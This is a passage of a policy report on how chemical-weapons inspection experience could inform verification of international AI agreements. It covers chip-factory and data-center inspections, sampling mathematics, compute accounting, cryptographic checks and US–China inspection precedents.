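The seven explanations also leave out how much governments value the weapons. Large armies have mostly decided that they can do without chemical weapons, while nuclear powers still build their defense around nuclear ones. A government that doesn't want a weapon loses little by accepting checks on it. This, rather than the design of the inspections, could explain much of why OPCW inspections have lasted and New START's did not.

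The choice of cases also introduces bias. The OPCW attracts attention because its inspections lasted, and governments may have agreed to them only because they expected little trouble. The biological weapons protocol would have been a harder test, but it never took effect.

### The conditions that survive

The best-supported condition for lasting inspections is that the host has much less to lose by admitting inspectors to a site than by refusing them. It fits Bushehr, Iran's closed enrichment plants, the teams that Syria admitted or refused, and Russia's nuclear bases during the war in Ukraine. Even intrusive inspections can meet this condition, as long as the host expects them to reassure other governments rather than expose a secret or help an enemy.

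Inspections also seem to last better when inspectors can return to work without a new agreement between rivals. After the pandemic disrupted inspections, the OPCW resumed them in steps, but those under New START never resumed. A standing body can restart inspections this way only while its members fund it, and it cannot force a government to admit inspectors.

The evidence is weaker for two other safeguards, letting a neutral office choose the sites and keeping accusations out of routine visits. Both remove an excuse for refusing inspections, and Iran's cancellation of the Cairo agreement shows how a political vote can end routine arrangements. Trade benefits give members a good reason to stay in a treaty, but they do little to stop a member from staying and obstructing inspections. Firms' agreement helps inspections begin and run smoothly, but it offers little protection if their government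 decides to stop the inspections.

War can stop inspections despite all of these protections. It made Ukrainian chemical plants too dangerous to visit, and it gave Iran and Russia reasons to keep inspectors away from the sites they most wanted to protect.

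## What inspectors would check at chip factories and data centers

No AI treaty provides for inspectors to visit data centers, so no such visit has taken place. Exporting governments make some checks on chip buyers, but no international body does.

The evidence therefore comes from design studies, in which researchers work out what inspectors could verify if governments let them in. Four come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. That goal gives them a reason to hope that verification is feasible, though they also list many unsolved problems.

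### Why the proposals focus on chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone with the data or algorithms can copy them and hide the copies, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives this as a main reason to build agreements around chips.

Few firms can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Baker notes that uranium and the equipment for processing it come from many more places.

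Chips are a stand-in for what governments would care about, the capabilities of AI systems. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit on computing power that stops a dangerous model this year may not stop it next year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that checking whether a developer obeyed a technical limit does not show that the limit makes AI safer.

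### What the proposals would verify

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. The draft agreement would also forbid keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

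If each H100 does 10^15 calculations a second, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the banned level. A data center with 100,000 of them would reach the banned level in under three hours.

Baker and colleagues would check only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They want inspectors to determine whether the uses that developers declare are real and follow the rules, and whether anyone is hiding large uses at a known or secret data center.

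Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six would track chip production, but only three would have inspectors visit chip factories.

### A visit to a chip factory

A treaty could limit how many AI chips each country may make and allow only approved designs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both as rules that factory inspections could check. If the treaty closed a factory, satellite images and electricity readings could confirm that it had stopped operating.

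The government would declare the factory's machines, designs and output, and inspectors would compare the declaration with what they found. They could start by counting the machines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the latest chips require ASML's machines, so inspectors could check for those to learn what kind of chips the factory could make. They could work out an upper limit on its output from the number of machines and the floor area.

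That limit could be loose, because the same machines can also make chips for phones. Suppose the factory can process 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints chips, each month, and each wafer yields 60 AI chips. If it declares 300,000 AI chips a month, they would use 5,000 wafers, and the other 15,000 should carry ordinary chips. If 5 percent of those 15,000 secretly carried AI chips, the factory would be making 45,000 undeclared AI chips a month.

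Inspectors would need a chip factory's production records. They could compare the wafers that entered the factory with the chips that left it and the chips it scrapped, much as chemical inspectors calculate a mass balance.

Next, inspectors could take a few chips from the production line. If the treaty required chips to contain a device that reports how people use them, Wasil and colleagues suggest checking samples for it, perhaps while the chips are still half finished. Baker and colleagues are less confident, and list matching a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved problem. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip during manufacture without adding any parts or changing its layout, so that even an electron microscope could hardly reveal the change. Samples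 could therefore show that a chip contains the required device, but would be weak evidence that nobody had sabotaged it.

The inspectors would also record serial numbers, so that others could follow the chips after they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip through testing and packaging, the step that joins it to its memory, until someone installs it in a monitored data center. They consider this technically sufficient today, partly because a secret factory could not yet make the most advanced chips. But they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A chip maker's production methods are at least as valuable as a solvent maker's catalyst, so inspectors would need managed access here too.

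Inspectors visiting factories would also miss the chips that firms have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide.

### A visit to a data center

A company that declared a data center with 100,000 AI chips would send a list of its hardware before the visit. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes modeling this list on the itemized inventories that nuclear plants give the IAEA. It would cover chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

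Inspectors could first check whether the cooling and power supply fit the declared number of chips. They would then pick chips at random from the list, read their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. Wasil and colleagues point to the numbered seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material, which show whether anyone has opened a container. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also propose that inspectors install cameras to confirm that no chips leave the building. They write that governments could begin this kind of counting immediately if they let inspectors in.

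Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder. Inspectors could question staff and read the company's records of its training runs, but a dishonest company could coach the staff and falsify the records. Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors read activity logs stored on the chips, which would probably require chips that keep logs the operator can't alter.

At many chemical plants, inspectors come back only after several years. Such long gaps would not work for data centers, since a data center could finish a banned training run in an afternoon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

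The studies differ on how to monitor sites between visits. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Cankaya wants as little manual inspection as possible, because people can steal secrets and cannot check millions of calculations a day. In Cankaya's design, cameras or guards would watch everyone who entered, inspectors would check randomly chosen pieces of monitoring equipment, and machines would do the rest of the checking.

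### How many chips to check

Suppose 1 percent of the 100,000 declared chips, or 1,000, are missing or have been swapped for weaker ones. If inspectors check one chip at random, they have a 99 percent chance of picking a good one. If they check n chips, the chance that all are good is about 0.99ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one problem, inspectors need 0.99^n to be no more than 0.05, where n is the number of chips they check. Solving for n gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 chips. The exact number is 298, because inspectors would not check the same chip twice.

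The number of chips inspectors would have to check hardly depends on the size of the site. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, they would have to check 294 at a site with 10,000 chips and 299 at a site with a million to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. The number depends much more on how small a loss they want to detect.

| Chips missing or swapped, out of 100,000 | Chips to check for a 95 percent chance of noticing |
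|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 16 | About 17,100 |

The last row uses the 16-chip limit from Scher and colleagues' draft. To reliably detect the loss of so few chips, inspectors would have to check about a sixth of the site. Cameras at the doors might be a cheaper way to enforce that limit.

The calculation assumes that the company can't predict which chips inspectors will choose and that inspectors always recognize a swapped chip. If they recognized only half of the swapped chips, they would need to check about 600 chips instead of 298.

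It also doesn't show how the chips were used. All 298 could have trained a banned model the night before and still be in the right place, with the right serial numbers and unbroken seals. A misused chip looks the same as before, whereas a drum of thiodiglycol is gone from the warehouse once someone has turned it into mustard gas.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Researchers propose checking how chips are used with a method closer to a mass balance, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator would declare what its chips did and prove as much of that as it could. Inspectors would then check whether the unexplained chip time was long enough for a violation.

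A data center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At 10^15 calculations a second per chip, a training run of 10^24 calculations takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 0.4 percent of the month's total. If runs of that size were banned, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of its chips' time to rule out a single one. Under a looser rule aimed at projects that use 5,000 chips for three months, a violation would take 5 percent of the site's chip time, so accounting for just over 95 percent would be enough.

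A low threshold therefore makes the inspectors' job much harder, even when an operator hides nothing. Limiting what the chips can do would make it easier. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer questions efficiently but not join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and equipment, but would not need to see any code.

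This would not stop training inside one group. At the same assumed speed, 128 chips would reach 10^24 calculations in about three months. The method would therefore work better for enforcing a rule against very large training runs than for enforcing Scher and colleagues' low limit.

### Checks that reveal only whether a firm complied

A company's model weights may be its most valuable secret, and its data centers also hold its customers' data. Inspectors who could read everything there could copy the model. Samples from chemical plants can also reveal secrets, so inspectors analyze them with blinded software that shows only matches with listed chemicals. Researchers hope to limit what inspectors see of computing in a similar way.

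Cankaya's proposal relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the data. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. Under the proposal, five things would happen:

1. A device on the data center's cable would copy the traffic, including the question and answer, and calculate hashes of it. Only the hashes would go to the foreign inspectors.
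2. The company would keep the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The company would have to put the matching data into a sealed computer system inside its own data center. If the data was missing or did not match its hash, the company would fail the check.
4. Separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would run the same model on the question again. They would check that the answer was the same and that the use was legal under the treaty.
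5. If the computers agreed, they would release only the result. For a legal request, this could be just the hashes that the inspectors had asked about.

The company could watch everything that left the sealed system, and the inspectors would never see the question, the answer or the model.

Some of the technology inspectors would need already exists. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Nuclear researchers have built systems that measure a warhead and give inspectors only a pass or fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic for a device that would record a data center's traffic without requiring both sides to trust the same processor, but it does not cover finding undeclared computers. According to Cankaya, engineers still have to build such a device and attack it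 to see whether it works.

Running the calculation again can also give a slightly different result, because AI chips round their numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. An honest company could then fail the check. Cankaya reproduced the exact results of a small model, Qwen3 4B, by simulating the order in which the original chips added the numbers. That is encouraging, but the software was a proof of concept and not built for speed.

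A second method, the zero-knowledge proof, would not need a sealed computer system. It shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. A company could prove that an approved model produced a certain answer while keeping the model's weights secret.

These proofs take far more computing than the original calculation. One early system, running on 128 processor cores with a terabyte of memory, took about an hour to produce a proof for a model with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single AI chip for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

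Cankaya used the zkLLM result to estimate how many chips it would take to check a company that has 200,000 chips and answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the chips produced proofs all day, they could check about 11,000 requests, or one in 1.6 million. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 percent sure that fewer than 0.028 percent of the day's requests had broken the rules. Reaching the same certainty for a model 100 times larger would take about 1,000 chips, if the computation needed for a proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests.

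The estimate is a projection rather than the result of a test on a real data center. Even 0.028 percent of 17 billion requests a day is almost 5 million. That may be too few to matter if the rule bans wide use of an unapproved model, but a single request could matter if the rule bans help with designing a weapon. The proof would show only that a certain model gave a certain answer, so a person or program would still have to decide whether the answer was dangerous.

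Frequent checks would produce many false alarms. If one in 10,000 checks failed because of a technical fault, 11,000 checks a day would produce about 400 false alarms a year. By comparison, OPCW inspectors recorded 11 issues requiring further attention in all of 2024. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating, but that cheaters could pass off violations as faults if governments ignored them. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failed check.

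### Where the chemical system fits and where it doesn't

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the OPCW as a model and proposes reports from the chips themselves, records from cloud companies that rent out computing, audits of large data centers, and challenge inspections. Syria's undeclared munitions cast doubt on the paper's claim that the OPCW's system makes secret weapons programs hard to maintain.

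| Chemical system | Possible equivalent for AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules that rank chemicals by danger | Classes of chips, ranked by computing power | The same chip can run a harmless model or a dangerous one |
| Thresholds in kilograms or tonnes | A number of chips at a site, or of calculations in a training run | Better algorithms make the same number of calculations more dangerous |
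| Yearly declaration | A list of chips and a record of their use | Chips can move, and a large site can finish a banned run in hours |
| Plant site | A chip factory or data center | Several data centers can train one model together, and one data center can serve many customers |
| Mass balance | Comparing available chip-hours with the hours the operator can explain | Both figures depend on records, because nothing physical is left to measure |
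| Sampling and analysis | Rerunning randomly chosen calculations | This works only if somebody recorded them at the time |
| Software that shows only listed chemicals | Sealed computer systems or zero-knowledge proofs that give only a result | No government has agreed on the list of banned uses, and the tools are unproven |

Movement is a bigger problem with chips than with chemicals. A factory uses up its phosgene when it makes pesticide, but a chip works for years and can change owners several times. A correct count in March could be wrong by April, because a company could move some of the chips. This is why Scher and Thiergart want to track chips from the factory onward and watch the doors of data centers.

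Computing also leaves no obvious residue for inspectors to find. By contrast, Baker points out that centrifuges scatter particles when they enrich uranium to weapons grade, and that inspectors can detect the particles from some distance. A company that had trained a banned model could copy the weights elsewhere and erase the records, and a later inspection of the chips might find nothing. So inspectors would need equipment on site before the violation, while chemical inspectors can sometimes find traces afterward.

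The third difficulty is that the owner of a data center may not be its user. The solvent maker knows what its reactors make, but a cloud company may rent the same chips to a bank in the morning and an AI developer in the afternoon without knowing exactly what either is doing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore proposes linking cloud companies' usage records to customers' verified identities. That would help inspectors trace a banned project, but it would also mean collecting information about many customers who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

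### Data centers that nobody declared

A government that wanted to break the agreement could also leave a data center off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding such sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail as it banned smaller amounts of computing.

Epoch AI has identified data centers that hold 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips in its count, using satellite images, permits and company documents. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and legal powers could find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, although this doesn't always show where the chips are. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

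Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size, with each chip doing 10^15 calculations a second, would reach the proposed ban's threshold of 10^24 calculations in about 28 hours. It would also have more than 600 times as many chips as the 16-chip groups that Scher and colleagues want to control.

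Other methods could cover part of this gap. Baker and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but a small secret project would have few employees who could reveal it. A complete record of new chips from the factory onward would gradually narrow the gap, since a hidden site would have to run on chips sold before tracking began.

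The size of the inspection system also depends on the smallest site that inspectors have to watch. If every site held 5,000 of the 20.2 million chips, there would be about 4,000 sites, compared with the 5,072 chemical sites open to OPCW inspection in 2024. If every site held 16 chips, there would be more than 1.2 million sites. Nobody knows the real distribution, and many chips sit in much larger data centers.

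### Cost and readiness

Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that inspecting data centers to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The estimate covered only direct inspection costs and assumed that engineers would first develop affordable ways to check the chips.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets, not estimates of what the equipment would cost. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, so at 1 percent, monitoring equipment for one data center of that size would cost $31 million. The OPCW's total budget for 2026 was €83 million. An agency that bought this equipment with members' dues would be far more vulnerable to late payments than the OPCW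 is, so the companies would probably have to pay for most of it.

The studies also differ on how soon inspections could start, partly because they have different rules in mind.

| Method or goal | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible immediately, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Possible with relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
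| Secure monitoring processors added to existing chips | One version could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Devices that record network traffic as hashes | Should take weeks or months to deploy, as a design goal (Cankaya); cheaters could probably get around them until researchers solve several problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Verifying rules on what data centers compute | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

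Cankaya's goal is the most optimistic. It allows weeks or months to install equipment that suppliers can already make, but nobody has yet tested the whole system against a determined attacker. Baker and colleagues' caution seems more justified for a treaty between rivals, because a government could secretly build a copy of the monitoring system and practice defeating it.

Even Harack and colleagues' five-year timeline may be too slow for some of the proposed rules. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model, inspectors who are ready in five years will have to watch smaller data centers than they would today.

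## Whether such inspections could be shielded from rivalry between the United States and China

American officials already visit Chinese firms to check what they do with controlled American technology. These visits continued, with a long interruption, while relations between the two countries got much worse. The visits are the closest available evidence of how inspections of chip buyers and data centers might fare.

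### American end-use checks in China

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer of an American product. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, a US government handbook for exporters, describes two kinds. Before a shipment, officials may check that the buyer is genuine. After it, they may check that the product is where the buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as promised.

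The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these checks, also escorts OPCW inspectors around American chemical plants. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) included $19.5 million for enforcement abroad and $3.6 million for work on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, an American officer in Beijing who wants to visit a factory must ask China's Ministry of Commerce, which schedules the visit and sends its own officials along. The buyer gets a letter naming the transactions in question, according to *BIS End-Use Checks*, a guide by the law firm Diaz Trade Law. BIS then rates the check as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the firm did not cooperate or the officer could not find the goods.

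The ministry can prevent a visit without refusing it, simply by not answering the request. A host government cannot do this under the chemical treaty, because the inspectors arrive when the notice period ends.

Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, told the Senate in 2023 that China had gone more than two years without scheduling a single check. In February 2022 BIS put 33 Chinese buyers on its Unverified List because it could not complete checks on them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*. Suppliers to a listed firm lose some licensing exemptions and must get a written statement from the firm before shipping goods that need no license. These rules are a nuisance, but the firm can keep buying, so China lost little by ignoring the requests.

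That changed on 7 October 2022, when the United States adopted a new policy on blocked checks and announced broad restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If a government's inaction blocks a check on a buyer for 60 days, the buyer goes on the Unverified List. After another 60 days it can go on the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. American suppliers generally need a license to sell anything to a firm on the Entity List.

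The threat worked quickly. In November 2022 Che Pan, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, wrote that Chinese firms were asking American officials to check them. In December Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the ministry had become more forthcoming, but that he had seen such changes of attitude before and would wait to see how long this one lasted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). By the end of May 2023, BIS had completed more than 90 checks in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023).

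The threat probably started the change, and easier travel after China ended its pandemic restrictions helped it continue. In September 2024 Axelrod himself dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But Estevez spoke on 6 December 2022, a day before China dropped most of its restrictions, and the firms had started asking for checks weeks earlier.

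| US fiscal year (October to September) | Post-shipment checks on China and Hong Kong | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | about 10,300 |

The figures come from the *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. They seem to contradict Axelrod, since they show 230 checks in the three years before October 2022. But they include Hong Kong, and they count checks BIS had approved, so some from 2021 and 2022 may have taken place only after China began to cooperate.

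BIS did not always follow up. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in its system, and 23 of those had never taken place. In 13 cases BIS had failed to put a buyer with a bad result on its watch list or to start an investigation. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce its controls. It blamed the previous administration for weaknesses in enforcement.

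### Where the checks stand now

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The internal watchdog's figures for China stop in September 2024, so it is unclear whether China has kept cooperating.

The threat behind the checks has weakened. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added firms to the Entity List every 35 days on average, but it added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The gap coincided with a trade truce between the two countries, which may explain it. If Chinese officials conclude that Washington won't use the list while the truce lasts, they have less reason to schedule checks.

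Checks in China also miss chips that reach the country under another buyer's name. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. An officer who visited every declared Chinese buyer would not have found those servers.

China has begun to build a similar system. Its export rules include a watch list of firms that fail to cooperate with checks, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compares to the American Unverified List. China controls many critical materials that American industry needs, so it could make the same kind of threat.

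### American inspectors in Chinese audit firms

American inspectors had more success with Chinese accountants. US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China refused to allow these inspections for years, saying that audit papers might contain state secrets. A 2020 US law provided for a ban on trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, and Congress later cut this to two.

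On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement lets American inspectors choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining the work of KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board announced that it had received full access.

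In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that, in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, the firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. It sent inspectors back that year. Routine OPCW inspections have never had to continue after findings like these. But the PCAOB's findings embarrassed two accounting firms rather than the Chinese government, so this was a fairly easy test of whether inspections could continue.

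The most sensitive firms could also avoid inspection by leaving American stock exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement on audit inspections, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading there, but leaving also meant that American inspectors would have no reason to read their auditors' papers. An AI agreement could have the same problem if governments moved sensitive projects to sites it did not cover.

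### Chips that report their location

Some American lawmakers would rather have chips checked remotely. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. Within six months of becoming law, the bill as introduced would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had gone somewhere else.

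*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes a proposal to send a chip a message from a trusted server and time the reply. Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds. Light covers 3,000 kilometers in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. The method is cheap, but it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

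On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said experts believed Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. Chinese officials then discouraged firms from buying the H20, although the United States had just agreed to let Nvidia sell it in China again.

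When China summoned Nvidia, location checks had been proposed but no law required them, so the proposal alone was enough to make the chips suspect. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some server shipments to catch smugglers, which gave China more reason for suspicion. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about any monitoring device that an American firm, acting alone, built into a chip.

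### Auditors at home and talks between governments

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and test a model itself or through outside experts. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese developers if they offer their models in Europe. The Commission mainly examines models rather than visiting data centers.

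In September 2026 six American companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The United States and China agreed that month to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ mainly on the dialogue's name. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

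Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent said the two leaders agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but that neither government put this in a written statement. The announcements mention talks, testing and warnings but no inspections.

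Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also requires data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. China objected, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), but the leaders met anyway. This is weak evidence that inspections could be shielded from the rivalry, because a government gives up much less by talking than by admitting inspectors.

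| Arrangement | Who checks whom | Does a rival's inspector enter a firm? |
|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | American officials check Chinese buyers | Yes, in China only |
| 2022 audit agreement | American inspectors check Chinese and Hong Kong audit firms | Yes, in China only |
| Chip location bills | Chips answer remote requests, and exporters report problems | No |
| EU rules for AI models | The European Commission checks developers that offer models in Europe | No |
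| White House accord | Outside auditors check American companies | No |
| US–China AI dialogue | Officials exchange views and warnings | No |

Only the end-use checks and the audit agreement involve a rival's inspectors, and neither lets Chinese officials inspect American firms. China admitted American inspectors because its firms would otherwise have lost access to American products or investors.

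### Civilian sites that armies also use

Russia's conduct during the war in Ukraine suggested that civilian sites are easier to keep open to inspectors than military ones. Most AI data centers belong to commercial firms, but their owners can switch them between civilian and military work much faster than a chemical company can switch a solvent plant.

The U.S. International Trade Administration's guide accuses China of deliberately blurring the line between civilian and military industry through a strategy called military-civil fusion. The U.S. military also relies on commercial firms. Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Each government could therefore claim that the other's commercial data centers were military sites, or refuse inspections of its own on the same grounds.

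The two governments could declare some data centers military and exempt them from inspection. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and exempts 5 percent of them. If each of those 50,000 chips does 10^15 calculations a second, they would reach 10^24 calculations, the limit in one draft treaty, in less than six hours. A training run a thousand times larger would take them about 231 days.

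An exemption of that size would therefore make a low limit useless, but it might be tolerable in an agreement that covered only the largest training runs. Even then, each government would need some assurance that the other was not adding chips to its exempt sites.

### A quota for a handful of firms

Specialists at the US Bureau of Industry and Security choose targets for end-use checks by looking for high-risk shipments, partly using intelligence reports. A visit therefore implies some suspicion, and a Chinese official can treat it as an accusation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board avoids this problem by inspecting auditors with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years, so a visit doesn't imply that the firm is under suspicion.

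An AI agency could work the same way. There are few leading developers, so inspectors could visit all of them and nobody could complain about the selection. Large data centers are also hard to hide from satellites. In these respects the agency's job would be easier than that of the OPCW, which can visit only a small share of its sites each year.

The two countries would still disagree about how many inspections each should receive. Suppose the United States declared 200 large data centers and China declared 40, and each received 20 visits a year. Inspectors would see half of the Chinese sites and a tenth of the American ones. If the same 40 visits were divided in proportion to the number of sites, about 33 would go to American firms and only seven to Chinese ones. China could call the equal quota unfair, and American companies could say the same of the proportional one.

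Inspections of chip makers and data centers would also be harder to keep mild, because monitoring equipment that ran all year would bother a firm much more than one short visit every few decades.

### Who would employ the inspectors

The talks between Washington and Beijing have no inspection staff and include no other countries. They also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An arrangement that depends on their rapport could end when either leaves office, or sooner if they fall out. The New START inspections, which also needed two rivals to agree, never resumed after the pandemic.

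A body with many members would suit the chip industry better than a treaty between only the United States and China, which could not provide for inspections of TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands. The most advanced chips depend on both firms.

China claims Taiwan and would object to any treaty that treated the island as a state. But the IAEA has inspected nuclear sites there for decades, even though Taiwan is not a member. An AI agency could copy that arrangement if China accepted it.

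The United States is the main political obstacle to a new international body. Trump has said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. The United States also owes most of the money missing from the OPCW's 2026 budget. A new body would need a source of income that no single member could cut off, such as fees from the companies it inspected.

The body would also have trouble hiring people. An OPCW or IAEA inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If it hired 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, at $500,000 each, their salaries would total $50 million, about half of the OPCW's 2026 budget. Paying less would probably mean hiring people who could not recognize a well-hidden violation.

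The rules would also need frequent revision, because AI systems change every 6 to 24 months. Members of the chemical treaty have rarely changed its lists of chemicals. If every technical update to an AI agreement needed American and Chinese approval, each government could withhold approval to gain leverage in other disputes. The agency's staff would need the power to make small changes themselves, but governments rarely give up that power.

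### Keeping accusations away from routine visits

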